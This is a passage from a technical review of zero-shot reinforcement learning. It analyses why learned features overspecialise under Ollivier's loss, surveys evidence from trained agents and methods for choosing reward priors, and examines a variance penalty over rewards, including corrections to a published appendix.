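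The features that VISR learned on a grid of 100 cells fit this reasoning. After 38.4 million steps of training, its five features and their random combinations divided the whole grid in many different ways. The network received no information about which cells were neighbours, so this structure came from the training objective.

VISR also learned useful features for 57 Atari games. It trained for 250 million steps without rewards, then used 100,000 steps with rewards to infer the task. Its mean score was 109% of the human level, compared with 40% for the same agent with random features. The medians were only 9% and 4%, so a few games account for most of the mean. *APS* (2021) gives inefficient exploration as one reason VISR struggles in harder tasks. These results show that a loss close to the one in Theorem 6 can work in practice, but VISR uses the version whose normalisation rules out the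 narrowest features.

### One feature, two states

Ollivier works out the exact loss completely for one feature in an environment where the agent can jump from any state to any other, known as a bandit problem. Let $s_1$ be the state where $\varphi$ is largest and $s_2$ the state where it is smallest. If $z$ is positive, the best policy jumps to $s_1$ and stays. If $z$ is negative, it jumps to $s_2$. Both signs are equally likely, so under white noise the average return is

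$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{\varphi(s_1)-\varphi(s_2)}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[\varphi(s)^2]}}.$$

The numerator depends on only two states, while a nonzero value at any other state increases the denominator. The best feature is therefore positive at $s_1$, negative at $s_2$ and zero everywhere else. Ollivier reaches the same result by following the gradient, which raises $\varphi$ at its maximum, lowers it at its minimum and, on average, leaves it unchanged in between.

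If the two states are equally common in the data, the two values are equal and opposite, and $z$ is proportional to $r(s_1)-r(s_2)$. The agent then compares the rewards in these two states, goes to the state with the higher reward, and ignores the rewards the user specified for all other states.

The formula also implies that the best pair is the two states that are rarest in the data. Under white noise, the reward in state $s$ has variance $1/\rho(s)$, and the average return grows with the sum of the two variances. The agent has the fewest transitions to learn from in the rarest states, so an error in the learned dynamics would be most likely there.

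An agent may have to pass through other states to reach the one it wants. On the way from state 3 to state 5 of the corridor, it spends $1-\gamma^2$ of its discounted time before it arrives, which is 19% for $\gamma=0.9$ and 2% for $\gamma=0.99$. The feature $(-9,-1,0,1,9)$ is nonzero at states 2 and 4 only because the agent passes through them, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 99 to 1. Ollivier's general condition is that the agent can reach every state and stay in it. Travel then changes the occupancy measures by order $1-\gamma$, and the bandit analysis holds up to an error of that order.

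At $\gamma=0.9$, the steps taken to reach a state still affect which states are chosen. The feature $(0,-1,0,1,0)$, which compares two states one step from the start, gives an average return of 11.4, higher than the 10.3 at which the alternating steps stopped. The alternating steps never reach this feature from the position feature, because they reinforce whichever states the first policies happened to favour.

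The condition of full reachability excludes agents that cannot stand still, and it is unclear how narrow the features become for them. A running robot, for example, passes through a cycle of poses, so its occupancy measure covers the whole cycle. The best single feature for two given policies is the difference between their occupancy densities, so it would cover those poses too.

### Smoother rewards

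One might expect a prior with smooth rewards to produce wide features. Ollivier shows that the agent still consults only two states, and that smoothness merely affects which ones. For a general Gaussian prior, the denominator in the formula above becomes $\|\varphi\|_K$, and the best feature is

$$\varphi(s)\propto\mathrm{Cov}\big(r(s),\,r(s_1)-r(s_2)\big),$$

with $s_1$ and $s_2$ chosen so that the difference between their rewards has the largest variance. Neighbouring states have similar rewards under the Dirichlet prior, so a second measurement close to the first adds little. Distant states are more informative.

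This example uses the corridor with the Dirichlet prior, random-walk data and $\alpha=0.1$, and lets the agent jump to any state. The difference in reward between the two ends has a variance of 16.0, compared with 8.4 between states 2 and 4. Under white noise, the variance is 10 for every pair. The best feature compares the ends and, up to scale, has the values $(-2,-0.95,0,0.95,2)$.

This feature is wide, nearly the same as position, but the agent computes $z$ with the Dirichlet inner product, which for this feature reduces to $r(5)-r(1)$. A reward of 2 in state 4 therefore gives $z=0$, even though the feature is 0.95 there. The smooth reward $(0,1,2,1,0)$, which peaks in the middle of the corridor, also gives $z=0$. Ollivier describes the feature itself as nonzero at two states for every Gaussian prior, but strictly this is true of the weights that $z$ puts on the reward. The feature spreads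 further because it is also the agent's best guess of the reward, and a high reward in state 5 suggests a fairly high one in state 4.

### Why narrow features suit the assumed rewards

This happens even when training works as intended. Suppose there are 100 equally common states whose rewards are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent can jump to any state, and we ignore the first step.

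If the feature compares two states, the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. The better reward exceeds the average of the two by half the absolute difference, and the mean absolute value of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. The agent therefore earns

$$\tfrac12\cdot\sqrt2\,\sigma\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\approx0.56\,\sigma$$

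per step. If the feature instead contrasts one half of the space with the other, it compares two averages over 50 states each. Independent rewards largely cancel in an average, which leaves a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{50}$, or $0.14\,\sigma$. The agent picks the better half and settles in one of its states, about which it knows nothing beyond the average. It earns about $0.08\,\sigma$ per step.

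| States in each of the two groups | Average reward per step | Chance that the reward in the chosen state is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.56\,\sigma$ | 25% |
| 5 | $0.25\,\sigma$ | 40% |
| 10 | $0.18\,\sigma$ | 43% |
| 50 | $0.08\,\sigma$ | 47% |

The narrow feature earns seven times as much as the widest one. It is also safer, at least for an agent that settles in a single state, because the agent has measured the state it goes to. Widening the features alone would therefore not make such an agent more cautious. A single VISR feature, which must be $+1$ or $-1$ in every state, would earn $0.08\,\sigma$ however it divided the states.

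With nine features, an agent could compare ten states exactly and earn $1.54\,\sigma$ per step, but it would still ignore the other 90. Comparing all 100 states would take 99 features and earn about $2.5\,\sigma$ per step. Ollivier proves optimality only for a single feature, so a better set of nine may exist.

Narrow features become a problem when users specify rewards unlike those in the prior. Suppose a user gives a reward of 1 to 30 of the 100 states, and the two measured states are a random pair. There is a 49% chance that neither is among the 30, in which case the embedding is zero, although going to almost any rewarded state would be easy. Ollivier attributes unwanted narrowness to a mismatch between the prior and the real tasks, and proposes mixing several priors or adding a penalty on variance.

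### Skills that maximise mutual information

A related result appeared earlier in research on skill discovery, where an agent without a reward learns a set of different policies, called skills. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies methods that maximise the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits. It represents each policy by its occupancy measure, a point with one coordinate per state. The achievable points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Because the return is linear in the occupancy measure, every reward has an optimal policy at some corner, and every corner is optimal for some reward.

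The mutual information equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each skill's occupancy measure from the mean over all skills. This divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. To maximise the mutual information, a method must give all its probability to the policies farthest from the mean by this measure. These lie at corners, so every learned skill is optimal for some reward.

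But the skills do not cover every reward. Barring coincidences in the distances, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, whereas there can be up to $|A|^{|S|}$ corners. With five states and three actions, there are at most 5 skills for up to 243 corners. In one of the paper's three-state examples, the method finds only two skills. Allowing more skills produces duplicates. An agent that picks the best of its skills will therefore perform suboptimally on many rewards.

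Ollivier cites this result as a sign that overspecialisation is inherent in the whole approach. The result supports the claim about policies, since these skills are as sharp as the policies of Proposition 2, but it is weaker evidence about features. In the example with 100 states, if $\gamma$ is close to 1, mutual information is highest with 100 skills that each stay in a different state, so together they cover the whole space even though each is narrow.

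Eysenbach and colleagues also found a sense in which such skills protect against unfavourable rewards. Suppose that the agent starts from an occupancy measure $\rho_{\text{start}}$, sees the reward and moves to a new measure $\rho_{\text{new}}$. Its cost is

$$\text{regret}(\rho_{\text{new}},r)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\rho_{\text{start}}),$$

so it pays for any return it misses and for the distance it has to move. If an adversary picks the reward, the best starting point is the mean occupancy measure of the learned skills. The guarantee assumes that the agent can move directly from one occupancy measure to another without collecting data, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. It also concerns an agent that adapts after seeing the reward, whereas a zero-shot agent runs $\pi_z$ as it is.

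### Evidence from trained agents

Two papers from 2026 give evidence on whether narrow features do harm in practice, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, agents do worse when their features lose diversity, while in the other, agents do better when their features become sparser. Neither paper uses the loss of Theorem 6 for training.

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, learned features by self-prediction, training a network to predict the features of future states from those of the current state and the next actions. Used alone, this objective made the features of different states grow more alike during training. In a simple navigation task, distant places received similar features. The researchers then added a regularisation term that pushes $\mathbb{E}_\rho[\varphi\varphi^\top]$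 towards the identity matrix, so that the features have equal size and do not duplicate one another. Even a small weight on this term stopped the features from growing more alike and significantly raised average returns on four simulated control domains.

They also compared the two versions on datasets that cover few behaviours, with four training runs each:

| Simulated robot | Self-prediction alone | With the regularisation term |
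|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 49.0 | 88.6 |
| Hopper | 54.6 | 75.5 |
| Walker2d | 97.5 | 101.3 |

The gain for HalfCheetah is far larger than the variation between runs, but the one for Walker2d is well within it.

This loss of diversity has a different cause from the one Ollivier describes. Self-prediction favours features that are easy to predict, and a constant is the easiest, whereas maximising return never favours a constant because it gives the agent no information about where to go. The regularisation term that remedies Ollivier's problem doesn't prevent this one. In the 100-state example, a feature worth 7.1 in one state, $-7.1$ in another and 0 in the rest satisfies the term perfectly, because its mean square is 1. Ollivier's algorithm includes the same term for numerical reasons. However, Jajoo and colleagues also scale each state's feature vector to a fixed length, which would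 exclude the two-state feature.

*Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) builds on TD-JEPA, which learns features by predicting the future features under each policy. It scales each state's feature vector to a fixed length, then adds a penalty on the sum of the features' absolute values. Because the length is fixed, the sum can fall only if the vector becomes more concentrated in fewer coordinates. Across 65 tasks, the average return on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots, rose from 661 to 714, and the average success rate on OGBench, a set of navigation and manipulation tasks, rose from 38.0% to 48.4%. The sparse version had a higher mean than the original in all 13 domains. In nine of those domains, it had the highest mean of all nine methods tested.

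Sparsity here means few active features per state, whereas Ollivier's narrow features are active in few states. For six states and two features, the patterns in the three papers look roughly like this:

| State | Self-prediction alone | Sparse within each state | Narrow across states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.60) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.81, 0.59) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| 3 | (0.79, 0.61) | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
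| 4 | (0.80, 0.60) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| 5 | (0.82, 0.57) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 6 | (0.78, 0.63) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

In the first pattern, $z$ responds to a reward in any state but gives little information about where it is. In the second, every state contributes to $z$, and the active coordinate shows roughly where the reward is. In the third, the agent can tell states 1 to 3 apart exactly but misses any reward in states 4 to 6. The gains from sparsity therefore don't justify features that miss rewards in most of the state space.

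Nakshbandi and colleagues attribute the gains to a better estimate of the reward. When few states carry a reward, least squares also assigns weights to features unrelated to it, which blurs the estimate $\varphi^\top z$. With sparse features, the estimate peaked more sharply at the goal and, in most domains, tracked the distance to the goal or the true reward more closely. A sharper estimate may not fully explain the gains, though, because in a large maze the success rate rose from 57.2% to 70.6% without a statistically significant improvement in how well the estimate tracked distance.

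## Changing the prior on rewards

Ollivier argues that overspecialised features reflect a mismatch between the prior and the tasks people care about. If so, the designer should change the prior and keep the objective. Ollivier also mentions penalising narrow features directly, but considers this less principled because those features are the best ones for the current loss.

The argument works for complaints about average performance. In the example with 100 states, a two-state feature works poorly for a user who rewards 30 of them, and training with a prior that included such rewards would account for this failure. The argument works less well for complaints about risk. Under any prior, the best policies maximise the posterior mean reward, so the agent in the hall would still gamble on the left room, and someone who fully accepts the prior could still object to that choice.

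### The cost of a wrong prior

A designer cannot check a prior without knowing which tasks users will bring. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, calculated what a wrong prior costs an agent that learns while it acts. Their main example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws a guess about the rewards from its current beliefs and takes the best action under that guess. If it acts for $H$ steps and the mean rewards lie in a range of width $B$, using the prior $\beta'$ when the true one is $\beta$ costs at most

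$$2H^2\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\beta,\beta')\cdot B.$$

The total-variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to the same event. In the worst case, the loss does grow this way.

A zero-shot agent doesn't learn from rewards as it acts, but a similar bound follows from the definition of its loss. If all returns lie in a range of width $R$, switching from one prior to the other changes any agent's average return by at most $R\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. Training on the wrong prior therefore lowers the average return by at most $2R\cdot\mathrm{TV}$, or 2% of the range if the total variation distance is 0.01.

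However, two reasonable priors can be at the maximum distance of 1, where the bound gives no protection. For example, the event "some state has a reward of exactly 0" has probability 0 under a white noise prior and 1 under a single-goal prior, since a single-goal reward is zero in every state but one.

An agent that learns can also correct a poor prior from experience, so over a long run its prior only needs to give the true rewards some small probability. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this helps little when the agent has few steps in which to learn. It doesn't help a zero-shot agent at all, because the agent commits to $\pi_z$ before it has collected any reward.

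### Goals need features that distinguish states

The best features for single-goal rewards are very different from those for Gaussian rewards. In the example with 100 equally common states, the agent can again jump freely between states, and we ignore the first step. A goal reward is 100 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. If a feature has the same value in $n$ states, the agent cannot tell which of them is the goal and has to pick one. The goal is in this group with probability $n/100$, and the agent then picks correctly with probability $1/n$. The group therefore adds $100\times\frac{n}{100}\times\frac1n=1$ to the average reward per step, whatever its size, so the average reward per step equals the number of different values that the feature takes.

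| Single feature | Average reward per step, white noise | Average reward per step, single goals |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero in two states, with opposite signs | 5.6 | 3 |
| $+1$ in one half of the states, $-1$ in the other | 0.8 | 2 |
| Position, numbered in equal steps around 0 | 1.4 | 100 |

The two-state feature is the best of the three for white noise, but it earns only 3% of the maximum for goals. The position feature identifies every goal, so it earns the maximum.

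However, features that tell states apart are not sufficient with the usual shortcut of training policies for $\varphi^\top z$. Touati and colleagues tested agents in a maze with the coordinates $(x,y)$ as features. The coordinates identify every location, but the agents failed to reach goals inside the maze because a reward of the form $ax+by$ is always highest at an edge.

Other features solve this problem. Suppose twelve places form a ring, like the hours on a clock, and the two features are each place's horizontal and vertical coordinates. For a goal at 3 o'clock, $\varphi^\top z$ is highest at 3 and falls equally in both directions until 9, so an agent that maximises it takes the shortest way to the goal. Touati and colleagues point out that two such features suffice for a ring of any size, and that $2k$ suffice for a grid with $k$ dimensions.

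### The duality of rewards and features

Ollivier explains the difference between goals and smooth rewards by a duality. The agent computes $z$ from averages $\mathbb{E}_\rho[r\varphi]$, in which $r$ and $\varphi$ play symmetrical roles. If $r$ is a spike at the goal $s^*$, the average equals $\varphi(s^*)$, so a feature that is zero almost everywhere gives no information about almost every goal. If $r$ is smooth, its value at one point also indicates its values nearby, so $\varphi$ can be a spike. Smoother rewards therefore permit less smooth features. The dual of a space of functions is the set of linear measurements one can make on them, and these measurements can be rougher when the functions are smoother.

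The duality describes which features can work, but not which are best. White noise is far rougher than a Dirichlet reward, yet the best single feature for it also consists of two spikes. Unlike with single goals, every state has some reward under white noise, so an agent that looks at two states always has rewards to compare.

### Mixing priors

Because each prior favours different features, Ollivier proposes training on several at once. The zero-shot loss is an average over rewards, so it is linear in the prior:

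$$\ell_{p\beta_1+(1-p)\beta_2}(\Phi,\pi)=p\,\ell_{\beta_1}(\Phi,\pi)+(1-p)\,\ell_{\beta_2}(\Phi,\pi).$$

At each training step, a program can pick one of the priors at random and use it to update a single shared set of features, value estimates and policies. The updates for both priors must use the same kind of error measure. The value estimates then converge towards those for the posterior mean reward of the mixture,

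$$r_z(s)=w_z\,r^{(1)}_z(s)+(1-w_z)\,r^{(2)}_z(s),$$

where $r^{(1)}_z$ and $r^{(2)}_z$ are the posterior mean rewards under the two priors, and $w_z$ is the probability that a reward with the embedding $z$ came from the first.

The designer also has to decide how large the rewards from each prior should be, because the loss adds their returns. In an equal mixture of white noise and single goals, the position feature earns $(1.4+100)/2=50.7$ per step and the two-state feature 4.3. (The agent can tell the two kinds of reward apart here, because single goals produce only a few exact values of $z$, which white noise almost never produces.) Dividing all goal rewards by 100 doesn't change the best features for either prior alone, but in the mixture the two-state feature now earns more, 2.8 per step compared with 1.2 for the position feature.

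Mixing does not strictly exclude narrow features either. If the two-state feature also gives the other 98 states tiny, distinct values, the agent still earns almost 5.6 under white noise and earns 100 with single goals of the original size, so this feature is nearly perfect for both priors. But if a user rewards 30 states that do not include the two main ones, $z$ is close to zero and the agent typically goes to one of the two main states, where it earns nothing. A real network could not separate such tiny values, so training on a mixture should in practice spread the feature out. Ollivier expects mixing to reduce overspecialisation but says it is unclear by how much.

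Some forward-backward agents already train on a mixture of this kind. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) both sample half of the training embeddings uniformly from a sphere. They get the other half by applying $B$ to random states in the dataset, which gives the embeddings of single goals.

### Functional reward encodings

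Frans and colleagues tested an explicit mixture of reward priors a year before Ollivier's paper. In their method, Functional Reward Encodings, an encoder network computes $z$ from 32 states and their rewards. Once the encoder has learned to represent rewards, they freeze it and train the policies on rewards drawn from the prior. This second stage maximises the same average return as the zero-shot loss.

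To find out what each part of the prior contributes, they trained agents on every combination of goals, random linear functions and small random neural networks, with the same total amount of training. The agents controlled a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The test tasks were to reach goals, move in a given direction, collect rewards from a randomly generated landscape and follow three hand-designed paths. The scores are averages over five training runs:

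| Rewards in training | Goals | Directions | Landscapes | Paths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |
| Goals and linear functions | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| Goals and networks | 52.0 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 58.6 | 33.8 |
| Linear functions and networks | 8.0 | 47.9 | 14.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| Linear functions only | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
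| Goals only | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Networks only | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |

The full mixture has the highest average, but it leads goals and linear functions by only 0.4 points, and the standard deviation between runs is about 7. If users will only ask for goals, it is better to train on goals alone. The agent trained that way scored 66.0 on goals, against 48.8 for the full mixture, but it was almost useless for directions and paths.

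The goal and direction tests closely resemble two of the training families, so good scores there are less surprising. Landscapes and paths are a harder test of whether a prior covers unforeseen tasks. Training on goals alone slightly outscored the full mixture on landscapes, and training on networks alone did so on paths. Nobody would have known before deployment which family to choose. The mixture protected against a wrong choice here, but it lost 17 points on the goal tests.

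Frans and colleagues also adjusted the prior by hand. They set most coefficients of the linear functions to zero because favoring simple rewards helped. In the maze, they removed the robot's position from these functions because including it made training unstable. They call their choice of prior "somewhat ad hoc" and leave open whether an optimal general prior exists.

### Tasks from recorded behaviour

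Another approach is to derive the prior from the dataset. Bendib and colleagues begin with the common practice of drawing $z$ uniformly from a sphere of radius 1. Let $\psi^\pi$ be the discounted sum of features that the policy $\pi$ collects, so that its return for the reward $\varphi^\top z$ is $z^\top\psi^\pi$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $\psi^\pi$ across policies, the returns for a given $z$ have variance $z^\top\Sigma z$. Averaged over the sphere, this is

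$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[z^\top\Sigma z\big]=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i,$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions of $z$ and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how much the possible behaviours vary in each direction. Suppose they vary in only five directions, with variance 1 in each. The average is then 0.1 for 50 dimensions and 0.005 for 1,000. Errors in training can easily hide such small differences between policies, a problem that Bendib and colleagues call signal dilution.

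The formula depends on the length of $z$. Some other implementations use a radius of $\sqrt m$, which would cancel the factor $1/m$, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the formula. As Bendib and colleagues raised the dimension from 50 to 1,000, agents trained on uniform tasks nearly failed on two of three simulated robots, while the scores of agents trained on tasks from the dataset were much more stable.

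They construct these tasks as follows:

1. Cut about 10,000 stretches of random length from the recorded trajectories.
2. For each stretch, add up the discounted features and scale the sum to length 1. Among all vectors of length 1, this $z$ gives the recorded stretch the highest return.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of several bell curves, to these vectors, and draw $z$ from it when training the policies.

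The third step lets the agent practise on tasks that lie between recorded ones. About 20 bell curves were enough. The researchers compared the full method with simpler ways of drawing $z$:

| Source of $z$ in training | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the sphere | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole trajectories | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Stretches of trajectories | 512 | 579 | 678 |
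| Mixture model fitted to stretches | 579 | 611 | 704 |
| Gain over uniform | 25% | 9% | 11% |

The 20% gain is an average across several ways of learning features. Scores were better in 13 of 15 tests and similar in the other two. For Quadruped, the 70-point gain in the table is smaller than the standard deviation for uniform sampling, which is 124.

In theory, this change should have no effect, because once the features are fixed, the best policy for $\varphi^\top z$ doesn't depend on how often $z$ comes up in training. The gains must therefore come from how well a network of limited size learns the policies. Bendib and colleagues trained the features before changing the task distribution, so their results don't show whether a better prior would prevent overspecialised features.

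Adding uniform tasks back into the training mixture lowered the scores of almost all methods, most clearly on Cheetah and Walker. Frans and colleagues found the opposite when they combined reward families, but each of their families was useful for at least some of the test tasks, whereas most uniform vectors only take up training time.

A prior taken from data also inherits the data's faults. Whole trajectories worked badly for Quadruped because many recordings consist mostly of failed movements, and the resulting tasks reward the agent for repeating them. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that the prior may underrepresent behaviours that are possible but rare in the dataset. Their tests cannot measure how much this matters, because all the test tasks are common movements such as walking, running and jumping.

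### When three priors lead to the same features

In a companion paper, *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025), white noise, single goals and scattered rewards all have the same optimal features. The result concerns agents that stay close to a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually the one that collected the data. At every step, the agent pays a penalty of $T$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its policy from $\pi_0$. For large $T$, a nearly optimal policy is

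$$\pi(a|s)\propto\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/T},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi_0$ afterwards. The agent replaces $Q$ with the estimate $\hat Q=z^\top\psi$, using the successor features of $\pi_0$. Ollivier proves that its gain over $\pi_0$, after subtracting the penalty, is

$$\frac{1}{2T(1-\gamma)}\Big(\|Q\|_A^2-\|Q-\hat Q\|_A^2\Big)+O(1/T^2),$$

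where $\|f\|_A^2$ is the variance of $f$ across the actions in a state, averaged over states. Only differences between actions matter, because an error that is the same for every action doesn't change the policy.

Both $Q$ and $\hat Q$ are linear in the reward, so the main term is quadratic in it, and its average depends only on the average products $\mathbb{E}[r(s)r(s')]$. Under white noise, these are $1/\rho(s)$ if $s=s'$ and 0 otherwise. A single goal is at $s$ with probability $\rho(s)$ and has reward $1/\rho(s)$ there, so the average of $r(s)^2$ is $\rho(s)\cdot 1/\rho(s)^2=1/\rho(s)$, and the products for different states are also 0. Scattered rewards have the same products up to a scaling factor and a constant, neither of which affects the best features. (The paper defines rewards on state-action pairs, but the calculation is the same.) The argument does not extend to the Dirichlet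 prior, under which the rewards of neighbouring states are correlated.

The optimal features are the reward functions for which the choice of action matters most, relative to their size. In a deterministic environment with $\gamma$ close to 1, they are the eigenfunctions of $\Delta^{-1}+(\Delta^{-1})^*$ with the largest eigenvalues. Here $\Delta=\mathrm{Id}-P_{\pi_0}$, $P_{\pi_0}$ is the transition matrix under the reference policy, and the star denotes the adjoint with respect to $\rho$. These functions vary slowly over long distances, like the clock coordinates on the ring. With $\gamma$ close to 0, the optimal features capture differences between actions in the same state. Ollivier suggests that forward-backward representations and Laplacian eigenfunctions may have done best in the comparison by Touati and colleagues because both come close to the optimal features.

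This is consistent with the two-state result because there the agent can leave the reference policy entirely and settle in the best state it has measured. Suppose that, in the 100-state example, $\pi_0$ picks a state uniformly at every step. An agent close to $\pi_0$ can only multiply the probability of each state by about $1+z\varphi(s)/T$. For a feature with mean zero, this raises the reward per step, before the penalty, by $z^2\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[\varphi^2]/T$. This gain averages $1/T$ under both white noise and single goals. The three features in the earlier table all have mean zero, so they all gain exactly this much. The narrow feature loses its advantage because the agent can no longer concentrate on one state.

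The drawback is a much smaller return. With $T=1{,}000$, the agent gains 0.001 per step, whereas an unrestricted agent with the two-state feature earns 5.6 under white noise. The proof also requires a large $T$, and Ollivier says it is unclear how far the approximation holds in practice. The paper gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features.

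## Adding variance over rewards to the objective

A different prior changes which place has the highest average reward, but the agent still spends all its time there. For the agent to weigh an uncertain reward against a certain one, the objective has to include risk. In an appendix, Ollivier does this by adding the variance of the return across reward functions to the loss. Under a white noise prior, the new term penalises policies that concentrate their time on states whose rewards the agent has not measured.

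### Two sources of variance

The penalised loss is

$$\ell_{\beta,\lambda}(\Phi,\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\beta}\,J(\Phi(r),r)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{r\sim\beta}\,J(\Phi(r),r),\qquad\lambda\ge0.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much average return the designer will give up for a smaller variance, and $\lambda=0$ restores the original loss.

$J$ is an expected return, so it already averages over starting states, chance events in the environment and the policy's random choices. Its variance therefore comes only from the reward function. The usual approach in risk-averse reinforcement learning, described in *An Alternative to Variance* (2023), instead penalises the variance of the total return between runs of a single task. If a robot's reward function is known exactly but the robot walks in gusty wind, its return varies between runs, but its variance in Ollivier's sense is zero.

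Ollivier's variance is also easier to optimise than run-to-run variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that maximising the mean under a limit on the run-to-run variance is NP-hard. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that there was still no efficient approach for rewards accumulated over a fixed number of steps. For fixed features, Ollivier's penalty is the variance of a quantity that is linear in the occupancy density, so it is a convex quadratic function of the density. On a finite set of states, minimising such a function over the polytope of achievable occupancy measures is a routine problem.

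The law of total variance splits the penalty in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{r}\,J(\Phi(r),r)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathrm{Var}\big(J(z,r)\,\big|\,z\big)}_{\text{conditional variance}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_z\,J(z,r_z)}_{\text{between-task variance}}.$$

Conditional variance comes from the residual reward, which the agent cannot observe. Between-task variance comes from differences between tasks that the agent can tell apart, because some embeddings have a higher expected return than others.

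The two corridor rewards that share the embedding 0.2 produce only conditional variance. One gives 1 in state 5 and the other gives 2 in state 4. Stopping in state 4 has a mean return of 9 and a variance of 81, while continuing to state 5 has a mean of 4.95 and a variance of 9.9. Continuing therefore scores better than stopping when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.057.

### The penalty under white noise

Suppose the prior is white noise and the agent computes $z$ by ordinary least squares. Split the occupancy density of $\pi_z$ into two parts,

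$$d=d_\varphi+d_\perp,$$

where $d_\varphi$ is the weighted sum of features closest to $d$, and $d_\perp$ is the remainder, which is orthogonal to every feature. The return splits in the same way:

$$(1-\gamma)\,J(z,r)=\mathbb{E}_\rho[d_\varphi\,r]+\mathbb{E}_\rho[d_\perp\,r].$$

The embedding fixes the average of $r$ times each feature, so it also fixes $\mathbb{E}_\rho[d_\varphi r]$. All the uncertainty therefore lies in $\mathbb{E}_\rho[d_\perp r]$. White noise rewards are independent with variance $1/\rho(s)$, so for any fixed function $f$

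$$\mathrm{Var}\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[f\,r]=\sum_s\rho(s)^2f(s)^2\cdot\frac1{\rho(s)}=\mathbb{E}_\rho[f^2]=\|f\|_\rho^2 .$$

Knowing $z$ does not reduce this variance for $f=d_\perp$, because $\mathbb{E}_\rho[d_\perp r]$ and $z$ are Gaussian and uncorrelated, and hence independent. The result is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(J(z,r)\,\big|\,z\big)=\frac{\|d_\perp(\cdot,z)\|_\rho^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In the corridor, the policy that walks right has the density $(0,0,0.5,0.45,4.05)$, whose squared norm is 3.37. The position feature accounts for 1.46 of this, which leaves 1.91 for $d_\perp$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the conditional variance of the return is 191, so the standard deviation is 13.8, while the expected return at $z=0.2$ is only 3.4. Averaging over all embeddings adds a between-task variance of 53.

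A second feature, worth 1 in state 5 and 0 elsewhere, would cut the conditional variance from 191 to 8.4, because the agent would then know the reward at its destination. With as many independent features as states, $d_\perp$ and the conditional variance are both zero. Penalising the conditional variance therefore makes an agent cautious only where its embedding does not determine the reward.

Ollivier's printed appendix departs from this result in three places:

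- Its prefactor is $1/(1-\gamma)$ without the square. For a fixed discount factor, a different $\lambda$ makes up for this, but the variance comes out 10 times too small at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 times too small at $\gamma=0.99$.
- It treats the rewards that share an embedding as if they averaged zero, when their average is $z^\top\varphi$. This drops the squared mean return from the calculation. What remains is the conditional variance, so the between-task variance goes missing.
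- Proposition 9, which states the conclusion, speaks of the projection of $d$ "onto the features". The derivation just above it projects onto their orthogonal complement.

The wording of Proposition 9 matters most, because a penalty on $d_\varphi$ would discourage the agent from using the information it has. Suppose the agent in the corridor stays in state 3, where the position feature is zero. Then $d_\varphi$ is zero, so a penalty based on the printed wording would also be zero. Yet the agent's whole return depends on the one state its embedding gives no information about, and the variance of that return is 500.

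For priors other than white noise, the same steps give a more general formula:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(J(z,r)\,\big|\,z\big)=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,s'\sim\rho}\Big[d(s,z)\,d(s',z)\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(r(s),r(s')\,\big|\,z\big)\Big].$$

### A pull towards the data

Ollivier suggests leaving out the projection and penalising the whole density, which is simpler to compute but overestimates the variance. The overestimate has some justification, because an agent estimates $z$ from a finite number of labelled states, so the part of the reward that the features capture is uncertain too.

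The average of $d$ under $\rho$ is always 1, so its squared norm is

$$\|d\|_\rho^2=1+\mathrm{Var}_{s\sim\rho}\,d(s).$$

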